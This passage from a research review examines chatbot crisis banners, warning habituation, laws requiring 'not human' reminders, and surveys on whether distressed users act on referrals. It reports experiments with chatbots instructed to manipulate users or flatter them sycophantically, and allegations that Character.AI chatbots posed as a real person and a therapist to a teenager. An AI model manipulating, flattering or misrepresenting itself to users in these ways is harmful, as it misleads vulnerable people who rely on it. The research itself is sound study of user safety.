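Design may not have caused the gap between browsers, because people choose their browser and the two groups may differ in other ways. Google later provided stronger evidence by testing a redesigned SSL warning in Chrome that used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

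Click logs measure only the last of the four outcomes. Someone who clicks through a warning may have read every word and decided it was a false alarm, perhaps because they know the site, while someone who turns back may have found the page alarming without reading any of it. This hardly matters to a browser company, since the person who turns back is safe whether or not they read the warning.

People can obey a browser warning with one click, by leaving the website, but following a crisis banner requires them to start something difficult, such as calling a stranger. Firefox users clicked past 10% of the warnings and so heeded 90%, but an equally well-designed crisis banner would get far fewer than 90% of its readers to call. The finding that people respond very differently to different designs of the same warning should still apply to crisis banners.

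### Habituation

People pay less attention to a message each time they see it, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

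The researchers then tried a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. People's attention declined much less, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

A single session in a scanner packs many warnings into a short time, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues repeated the work over a five-day working week in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). They found the same decline in attention and the same advantage for warnings that changed. Attention partly recovered overnight when people saw no warnings, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. Four variations of the warning were enough to produce the benefit, the researchers said, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

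*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured what people decide, which brain activity and gaze do not show, in a field experiment with permission warnings. People heeded the standard warnings substantially less over the three weeks. With changing warnings, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain in attention and adherence at 20%.

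A chatbot's standing disclaimer is close to a worst case for habituation, since a daily user sees the same words in the same place hundreds of times a year. Most users never see a crisis banner, but those who do may see it often. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts every night for a month could see the same banner 30 times, and by then may barely notice it.

False alarms also teach users that warnings don't apply to them. A novelist who has dismissed a dozen banners while writing a dark book may dismiss the next one just as quickly during a real crisis.

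In the five-day study, attention recovered only partly even after a night without warnings, so hiding a dismissed banner for about two hours, as Anthropic does, probably restores little. The gap may still be worthwhile because it spares users some irritation. Gemini's crisis option is always visible, so attention to it cannot recover. Both companies could rotate a few layouts with little downside, provided the call button stays where people expect it.

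### Experiments on chatbot disclaimers

Experiments with chatbots mostly test the standing disclaimer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this research and found that nearly all the studies measured reliance, which is how far people follow the chatbot's advice. Few directly measured two earlier steps, doubting an answer and checking it. So when a disclaimer makes no difference, it is often unclear whether people overlooked it or read it and were unmoved.

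One of the older and more encouraging results comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), in which 400 people answered two hard logic questions and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, then answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a line reminding them to verify the information.

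On the logic questions, this group followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. More elaborate designs, such as highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high, did not have this effect.

For the jars, the researchers calculated how far people moved towards the advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5. The reminder lowered the average weight. People trusted the advice less in general, but they became no better at choosing when to follow it. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that its effect might not last in everyday use.

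Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that many users will recognize from ChatGPT. They asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice, presented as ChatGPT's, in favor of the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

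The word "fail" in the title overstates the findings. The students rejected most of the advice anyway, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. For three of the four groups, a banner stayed above the chat throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

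The plain label made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. The two longer labels reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But participants who saw a label remained about as sure they were in the right, and about as reluctant to make amends, as those who saw none.

The drop in trust means at least some people read the longer labels. The plain label is harder to interpret because Ibrahim and colleagues do not report checking who noticed the banner. People may have overlooked it, or they may have already known they were talking to a machine.

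A small benefit from the longer labels also remains possible. The confidence intervals for these labels included reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect of interest.

Making a disclaimer more visible may affect users' effort more than their trust. In the pilot study *Mind Over Machine*, Schneider and Kharlamova (2025) made ChatGPT's disclaimer stand out more. People took longer to respond and monitored their own work more.

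*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people by a high school student, compared disclaimer positions on short paragraphs of advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 with a small one at the end, 3.40 with a bold one at the end, and 3.26 with a banner at the top. The differences were not statistically significant.

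People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question can't have measured influence very well. That may be why the ratings did not differ between positions.

Todkar also reports that some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more. Similarly, the students in Henan trusted labeled bots more.

### Specific warnings during the conversation

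Warnings had a far larger effect in an October 2026 experiment. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them used an interface called DISARM that pointed out the manipulation as it happened.

After the chatbot's third reply, these users saw a notice in the middle of the screen that named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. A short tutorial followed. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the flagged wording and an explanation of the tactic.

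Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when there were no notices and 3.3 points when there were, a reduction of 78%.

DISARM differed from Ibrahim and colleagues' banner in its wording, timing, tutorial and amount of explanation as well as its placement, and the chatbots were trying to do different things. Smith and colleagues did not test these features separately, so we can't conclude from these studies that a warning works inside the conversation but not in a banner above it.

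The specific content may explain most of the effect. Blanchard and colleagues' review is consistent with this. It found that general reminders that AI makes mistakes had the weakest and most mixed results, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

DISARM's labels also had an advantage over a crisis banner because they did not depend on a detector. The chatbot planned each tactic before using it, and the interface drew on that plan to label the tactic. When the researchers tried a classifier that read only the conversation, it barely agreed with human judges.

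Even with the notices, about 40% of users' messages showed no resistance to the chatbot. The notices changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their stated intention to act on its advice.

The clearest evidence on placement comes from a pilot in which 12 people tried an early version. They used the tags under the replies, which took no effort to read. They rarely used a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic so far, and said it contained an overwhelming amount of information.

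Timing also mattered, because the first notice sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply it referred to. The team therefore delayed it. Participants had little reason to open the explanations when the manipulation was already obvious. Similarly, someone who already knows the crisis line's number might have little reason to read a crisis banner.

### Five placements compared

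None of these experiments compared the main warning positions within one live chat, so the ratings below are inferences from separate studies.

| Placement | Likely attention | Interruption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer under the chat | Low, and lower with use | None | The same words for every user and topic |
| Notice at the start | Moderate the first time, then low | Brief | Out of sight by the time a user mentions suicide |
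| Line inside the reply | High, because the user is already reading there | Slight | Scrolls away, and becomes routine if every reply has one |
| Separate banner | Fairly high when it first appears | Slight to moderate | Easy to dismiss or to read around |
| Screen that the user must dismiss | Almost certain to get a glance | High | People may click it away unread, and it cuts them off in the middle of a conversation |

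A footer suits a message that nobody needs urgently, but companies and their critics disagree about how visible even that message should be. In the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan called for a much more prominent disclaimer on Google's AI-written search summaries. Google replied that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention. If they do, that advice is better placed, because people read the summary and may never reach the disclaimer below it.

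For a crisis referral, the same reasoning favors including a line in the reply as well as a banner. The user is already looking at the reply, where the chatbot can connect the referral to what the person has just said. The banner stays visible when the reply scrolls away, and its button saves the user from copying a number. Each can also serve as a backup for the other, since a classifier may detect a risk that the model missed. If both appear every time, though, the user sees the referral repeated twice as often.

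A screen that blocks the chat gets the most attention and carries the most risk. Full-page browser warnings, which block websites that may be dangerous, can change what people do. But blocking a chat in the same way may cut someone off just after they have put a suicidal thought into words for the first time.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a search for ways to make people think harder about a chatbot's answers. The researchers dropped several early ideas, such as shaking text and randomly alternating capital letters, because these mainly got in the way, and kept designs that directed effort towards the task or the answer. By that standard, a full-screen crisis message is hard to justify if the user only has to find the button that closes it. Asking whether the person is safe right now would at least direct their effort to something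 useful.

Smith and colleagues' compromise was one notice that everyone had to see, followed by tags that users could open or ignore. A chatbot could apply this to crises by showing a prominent banner the first time a detector finds a risk and a small, permanent button after that. The idea is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it, as they all dealt with bad advice or the use of AI rather than suicide.

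### From browsers and contracts to a person in distress

Habituation is the finding most likely to carry over to crisis messages. It appears in basic visual processing by the second time people see a warning, before they have had much chance to consider what it means. There is no obvious reason people would not habituate to crisis banners too, although a message that matches someone's situation may hold their attention longer than a routine security warning.

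The exact rates from browsers and contracts are much less useful. The NameDrop participants wanted to finish a sign-up form, and Chrome users wanted to reach a website. A person in crisis may want relief, company or a reply, and may be looking for the help the banner offers. Wanting that help could make them more likely to notice the banner than the participants in these studies were, but exhaustion, tears or alcohol could make them less likely to take in even a short sentence. Studies of calm people can't show which effect is stronger.

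The chatbot experiments apply better to standing disclaimers than to crisis referrals, because they tested whether a warning made people more careful with a chatbot's advice, which is the purpose of a standing disclaimer. Their results give little reason to expect that a warning about possible mistakes would protect someone whose chatbot is agreeing with their hopelessness. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the longer labels felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot, and that feeling may be part of why such a chatbot influences people.

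Unlike a disclaimer, a crisis referral doesn't need to lower the user's trust in the chatbot, and a user who trusts the chatbot may be more willing to follow its suggestion to call someone. A design that works well as a disclaimer could therefore work badly as a referral. More visible messages also aren't always better for someone who is already isolated. Two researchers argue that even reminding such a person that they're talking to a chatbot could worsen their distress, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

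Researchers could narrow this gap without putting anyone in danger. They could show different banners to people who have had suicidal thoughts, at a calm moment and with a clinician available, and then test what they remember. That would not measure the effects of acute distress. A company could go further by randomly assigning different banner designs to users its detector flags, while still giving everyone a crisis referral.

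### What companies report about their crisis banners

A company that runs a crisis banner can count how often it appears, how many people open it and how many dismiss it. Anthropic's website hides the banner for two hours after a user dismisses it, so it must register the dismissal. The suicide and self-harm percentages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, described earlier, measure only the model's replies, not whether users looked at the banner.

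A high dismissal rate could mean that people in crisis reject the banner, or that most of the flags are false alarms. In the earlier worked example, only 12% of flags were right, so 1,000 banners would reach 120 people at risk and 880 who were not. If 90% of all these users closed the banner, 100 would have kept it open, and anywhere from none to all of those 100 could be people at risk.

Companies could make these figures more informative by reporting the first time a user sees the banner separately from the fifth or the twentieth, which would show habituation directly. They could also report how quickly people close it, since a user who does so within half a second has almost certainly not read it. Someone who closes it after 20 seconds may well have read the phone number and decided not to call.

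## Do reminders that a chatbot is not human protect users at risk?

Twelve US states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. China has had national rules since July 2026. Supporters hope that people who remember they are talking to a machine will depend on it less. In February 2026, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may not work and could harm some of the people they are meant to protect.

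### What the laws require

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, requires an AI companion to tell users, in writing or aloud, that they are not communicating with a human. The companion must give this notice at the start of an interaction, although the opening notice is required only once a day. If the interaction continues, the companion must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Adults and children get the same notice.

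California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours.

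China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer ongoing emotional interaction. These services must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. They must also give a separate reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to everyone.

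| Law | Who is covered | When a reminder must appear | What must follow signs of suicide risk | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | A referral to a crisis service | The law has no section on reporting |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | Adults: only if they could be misled. Known minors: every three hours | A referral to a crisis service | From July 2027, the yearly number of referrals and the protocols in use |
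| China, since July 2026 | Users of services offering ongoing emotional interaction | A notice that it is AI, repeated for users who seem dependent | Encouragement to seek help; if life is in danger, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | A safety assessment at launch and once the service is large |
| California's Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 | Children | Periodically during long sessions | A referral; if the threat is imminent, an alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a crisis line | Summaries of independent audits, the first due by 2029 |

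Hawaii's law also requires disclosure and a crisis protocol. Tobey and colleagues note that it is the only one of the twelve laws with no exception for chatbots used in business or for other narrow purposes.

New York's law on AI companions may not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots.

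Reminders shown every three hours also miss people who chat in shorter sessions. A 15-year-old in California who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night may never see a timed reminder, while a New Yorker with the same habit would see the opening notice every day. Neither state's law defines a continuing interaction, so it isn't clear whether the three hours start over after a break for dinner.

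All twelve state laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without one. New York counts self-injury as self-harm whether or not the person wants to die, so users must get a referral in either case. New York and California both require the non-human notice to be "clear and conspicuous" but do not use those words for the crisis referral. A company could therefore follow the text of these laws and still make the non-human notice more visible than the more urgent crisis referral.

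China's approach relies much more on other people. Companies must collect details such as an emergency contact when users register, and promptly reach that person or a guardian if a user's life appears to be in danger. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works similarly, but only for users who set it up. The Chinese rule could help someone who would never call a crisis line, though users would lose some privacy from false alarms.

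California's reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from them. The reports will be hard to interpret because the law requires companies to give the number of referrals, but not the number of users, false alarms or people who opened the referral. A company's count could double because its detector improved or because it has twice as many users. New York's law has sections on definitions, prohibitions, notifications, enforcement and severability, but none on reporting, according to the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025).

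California is about to remove the three-hour reminder that SB 243 requires for children, according to the text of Adam's Law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Eichen and Leong say the law takes effect in January 2027, but the new periodic notice for children does not become compulsory until July, so as written, the law leaves California with no timed reminder for six months. After that, children's accounts will by default allow one hour per session and two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely appear.

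Under Adam's Law, companies that let children use their chatbots must also test, by January 2028, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Requiring these tests is better than requiring reminders at fixed intervals, because testing can show what happens after a message appears.

The states whose laws start in 2027 require reminders on different schedules. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. From January 2027, New York will also bar companies from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

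### The reasoning behind reminders

Supporters of reminders worry that some people start to treat a chatbot as someone who cares about them, and then rely on it instead of friends, family or professionals. A reminder is supposed to make the user give less weight to what the chatbot has written and, ideally, talk to a person.

Reminders could work even for people who already know the chatbot is not human, because they may not have that fact in mind during an emotional conversation. *Beyond humanism*, an article about relationships between people and chatbots, describes how users who know they are conversing with a computer can still feel they are talking to "someone".

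Reminders might also keep users from relying on a chatbot for help in a crisis. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of human-like technology and mental health, warns that chatbots may create an illusion of human help. People with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot cannot provide care in a crisis. Someone who believes a person is following the conversation might wait for help that nobody is sending.

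The required notices don't quite address that danger. New York's notice states that no human is replying, but not that nobody will come to help. Some descriptions of the law also make the notice sound harsher than it is. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo, describes the law as also requiring a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section contains no such requirement.

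An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include reminders that a chatbot is not human. However, a post on a University of Oxford blog questions whether a short notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from their tendency to see a mind in anything that talks.

### Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections

Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on earlier studies of people who use chatbots and on research into how people become close to each other.

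They argue that most users already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Part of their evidence comes from their research on Replika, a companion app openly advertised as AI. *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, which they wrote with three colleagues, analyzed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. In an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) that people had formed long-term friendships and romances with Replika while fully aware that it was AI.

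*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) describes how users valued Replika's support more when they had no one else to turn to, and how some felt that the chatbot had needs of its own that they had to meet.

The Reddit posts show that someone can know a chatbot isn't human and still be strongly attached to it, but without a similar group of users for comparison, they can't show that reminders make no difference. People who post about their companion online may be more attached than most users, and may understand the technology better than a typical 13-year-old. Laestadius herself says that someone can know a chatbot isn't human but still feel that it is a bit sentient, and this is just when supporters would expect a reminder to help.

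Campos-Castillo also argues that some people confide in a chatbot because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could increase the dependence it is meant to reduce. *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, provides experimental support for the first part of this argument. Participants talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed that a person did.

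This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know the chatbot isn't human. If a reminder tells them nothing new, it's unclear why it would make them confide more. Perhaps it brings a known fact back to mind, but then it could also weaken their attachment to the chatbot, as lawmakers hope. Greater openness also has a benefit for users at risk, because a detector can't respond to suicidal thoughts they never mention. But users who confide more give up some privacy, since companion apps don't have the same legal confidentiality protections as therapists.

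The more worrying objection is that reminders could distress users. Campos-Castillo refers to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't human. According to UW-Milwaukee, she and Laestadius think a reminder is riskier when someone turns to the chatbot out of loneliness than during a less emotional conversation. Some Replika users in their research described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved so strangely that it broke the illusion of a relationship.

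However, a line of text beside the chat is very different from a friend who suddenly becomes unrecognizable. The Replika finding applies best to reminders that the character itself delivers, as New York's law allows. A notice in the interface might avoid some of the distress, but the Replika researchers did not test this.

The most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage a vulnerable person to think about leaving this reality to be with the chatbot. Campos-Castillo says a young person who died by suicide wrote in a final message of wanting to join a chatbot. This is evidence that such a wish can occur, but not that a reminder caused it. She also mentions two teenagers who had written about moving to another reality, and says it's unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other stresses caused both. These cases justify caution about the wording and timing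 of reminders, but we can't tell from them how often a reminder might cause this kind of harm.

Laestadius disagrees with lawmakers only in part. She supports safeguards and would prohibit any chatbot from lying about what it is, but she objects to unprompted reminders that a chatbot is not human when users already know this and may be upset.

She and her colleagues would rather reduce dependence by giving people other sources of support. They use power-dependence theory, from sociology, which holds that people depend more on a source of support when they have fewer alternatives. A reminder doesn't add alternatives, but a chatbot could do so by helping someone find a local group or practice making friends. This proposal is no better tested than the reminders.

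### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after months of using the app. At the time, Character.AI displayed a standing disclaimer with its chats, reminding users that everything the characters said was made up.

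The complaint alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. It also alleged that the chatbots had presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that he had come to no longer want to live outside the world of the app. If so, the chatbots contradicted the disclaimer, and they responded to him while the disclaimer did not.

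Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that the boy knew the character he talked to most was not a real person. That fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's view that people can understand what a chatbot is and still become deeply attached to it. But one case can't show whether a clearer or more frequent reminder would have helped, and suicide does not have a single cause.

The company expressed its condolences and announced several changes, including a revised disclaimer that the AI is not a real person. In court, it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

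In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. A judge assumes the allegations are true this early in a case, so the ruling did not establish what had happened or whether the disclaimer was adequate.

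The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether a notice that the characters were fictional was enough warning for a 14-year-old.

### Testing reminders directly

The plain "AI, not human" banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the notice that New York requires, and it made no detectable difference. But each participant used the chatbot in a single sitting, so the result is weak evidence of how a mid-conversation reminder would affect someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every day for a year.

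Another experiment suggests that knowing a chatbot is not human can make it less comforting. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they were told a reply came from AI.

Both sides of the debate could use this result. Supporters of reminders would expect users to become less attached to a less comforting chatbot, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would worry that a lonely person would lose some of the little comfort they have. The important question is whether that person then turns to someone else, and the experiment did not follow people long enough to find out.

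A decisive trial would randomly assign regular users of a companion app to different reminders and follow them for at least several weeks. All users would still get crisis referrals.

| What the group sees | Why include it |
|---|---|
| A notice at sign-up only | Provides the baseline |
| A non-human reminder every three hours | Tests the rule in New York's law |
| A break reminder every three hours that doesn't mention AI | Shows whether any effect comes from the words or from the interruption |
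| A non-human reminder that also suggests contacting someone the user trusts | Tests whether people need something to do next |
| A non-human reminder that pauses when the user seems distressed | Tests Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about timing |

Researchers testing these reminders would need to measure dependence on the chatbot, contact with other people, suicidal thoughts and use of outside help. Time spent in the app would not be enough, because someone who closes it after a reminder may have gone to see a friend or may be alone and feeling worse.

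The trial would also have to be large. Suppose 2% of users in the baseline group develop suicidal thoughts during the study and a reminder raises this to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 13,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. These percentages are illustrative, but a typical university study would be far too small to detect such a rare harm.

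Laestadius told Kokal that an emotional crisis is very hard to reproduce in a laboratory and that ethical approval would be difficult to get. Chatbot companies hold the data, and she would like them to share it with researchers and commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

Researchers could also run a cheaper but less reliable test by comparing states with different laws. Companion apps have had to give timed reminders to adults in New York since November 2025, but not to most adults in California. Researchers could compare how use of the same app changed in the two states after that date. In 2027 they could do the same for teenagers in Washington, where reminders must be hourly, and neighboring Oregon, where they must appear every three hours. These comparisons only work if companies follow each state's minimum rather than apply the strictest rule everywhere.

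## Do people at risk use the crisis services they are shown?

Few people seem to contact a crisis line because a chatbot suggested it, although many look for help elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from two surveys of people who had turned to a chatbot while in distress. The surveys describe what people did next, but they can't show how a crisis referral affected it because neither randomly assigned which users saw one.

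### What 53 people did after a crisis conversation

Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 US adults through the nonprofit Mental Health America in May and June 2025. All had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, meaning distress too strong for their usual ways of coping. They wrote about the occasion they remembered best, including why they chose a chatbot and what they did afterwards. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

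None of them reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One person became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

But 60% of the 53 participants took some other constructive step: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One person said the chatbot had kept them going until they could call their regular therapist in the morning. Counting only calls to crisis lines would have missed the roughly 20 people who turned to a professional or a peer.

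Another 16% went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is plausible, but some people may have slept because they were exhausted.

Only four of the 53 said active suicidal ideation had led them to the chatbot. For 40%, the reason was relationship trouble or another distressing event involving someone close to them, for 28% it was an existing condition that had become worse, and for 25% it was a general feeling of being overwhelmed. Someone who has just argued with their family may not think a suicide line is meant for them, although 988 also takes calls about other mental health crises. With only four people in the most relevant group, the survey provides very little evidence about users who are thinking of killing themselves.

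The zero is also less surprising because few people in distress use crisis lines at all. In *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) report that 6% of US adults in serious distress had used 988 for themselves. The share who call during any one crisis is presumably lower. If it were 2%, a group of 53 would include no callers about a third of the time, whatever the chatbot had told them.

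We can't calculate uptake, the share of people shown a source of help who then use it, from this survey either. The researchers did not collect transcripts, so they couldn't check how many of the 53 had seen a referral.

More than half of the people surveyed had never tried a crisis line, while only 8% had never turned to friends in a crisis. Of the 25 or so who had used a crisis line, three said they would often or always be likely to use one.

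Ajmani and colleagues explain their findings with the "stages of change" model, in which people contemplate a change, prepare for it, and then act. On this view, someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis already wants help but isn't ready to phone a stranger. The researchers would like chatbots to help users prepare, for example by choosing one person to contact and deciding what to say. Several of the 16 clinicians and advocates they interviewed made similar suggestions. The model fits the accounts well, but the team adopted it after noticing the fit, so the same accounts can't be used to test it.

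### Do referrals lead people to professionals?

A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), included many more people who had thought about suicide. It covered 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. About half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves during that year. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

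Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support at least occasionally to 89.1% of these users, and very few of those people objected. The reported approval rate was 97.9%, but this probably includes some who answered that it depends on the situation, because the researchers elsewhere put outright support for referrals and several other helpful behaviors at 72% to 87%.

Yet the suggestion had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Varadarajan and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 1.09. The odds of an event compare how likely it is to happen with how likely it is not to:

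*odds = chance that it happens ÷ chance that it does not*

If 20 out of 100 people contact a professional, the odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 2 would double the odds to 0.5, which is about 33 people out of 100 rather than 40.

The table converts the survey's main results into this form. The 20% starting figure is only an illustration, and the ranges come from the 95% confidence intervals.

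| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio (interval) | What a starting 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot suggested professional or crisis support | Contacted a professional | 1.09 (0.66 to 1.86) | 21% (14% to 32%) |
| Chatbot suggested professional or crisis support | Contacted a trusted person | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.39) | 19% (13% to 26%) |
| Chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer | Contacted a trusted person | 2.00 (1.34 to 3.49) | 33% (25% to 47%) |
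| User was already in therapy | Contacted a professional | 2.33 (1.56 to 4.44) | 37% (28% to 53%) |

Participants rated how often a chatbot made each suggestion, from never to almost every time, so the ratios for suggestions probably compare users who got a suggestion more often with users who got it less often, not users who got a referral with users who got none.

The range in the first row runs from a clear fall in contact with professionals to a rise of more than half, so it doesn't show that referrals are useless. The survey was also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because only about 22 people had never received such a suggestion. The question about outcomes covered any source of professional support, so we can't tell from the answers how many people had called a crisis line.

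People who are told most often to seek professional help may also differ from other users. A chatbot has more reason to recommend help to someone who is getting worse, and that person may find it harder to make the call. If so, referrals could work and still show no association with contact. But someone who already sees a therapist every week may report contact that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

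The doubled odds when a chatbot suggested a friend or relative are more encouraging but have the same weakness. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned a sister they get on with, and that user was probably more likely to call her anyway. Contacting a professional was also more strongly associated with being told to contact a friend than with being told to contact a professional. Friends may help people get care, or people with close friends may seek more help of every kind.

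The suggestion to contact a friend is still worth testing properly, since a chatbot can easily make it alongside a crisis referral. It would need some care, because the people at home cause some users' crises.

### The reply people would want

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible chatbot replies to a hypothetical user who says they are thinking about suicide and partly want to act on those thoughts.

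Three of the replies directed the user to a crisis service or another person. The chatbot could show standard crisis resources at once, acknowledge what the user had said and then show the resources, or connect the user to a human immediately. In the other three, the chatbot kept talking first. It could ask a few safety questions before giving tailored resources, ask what kind of help the user wanted while offering options, or continue the conversation and give resources only if the user asked or was in clear danger.

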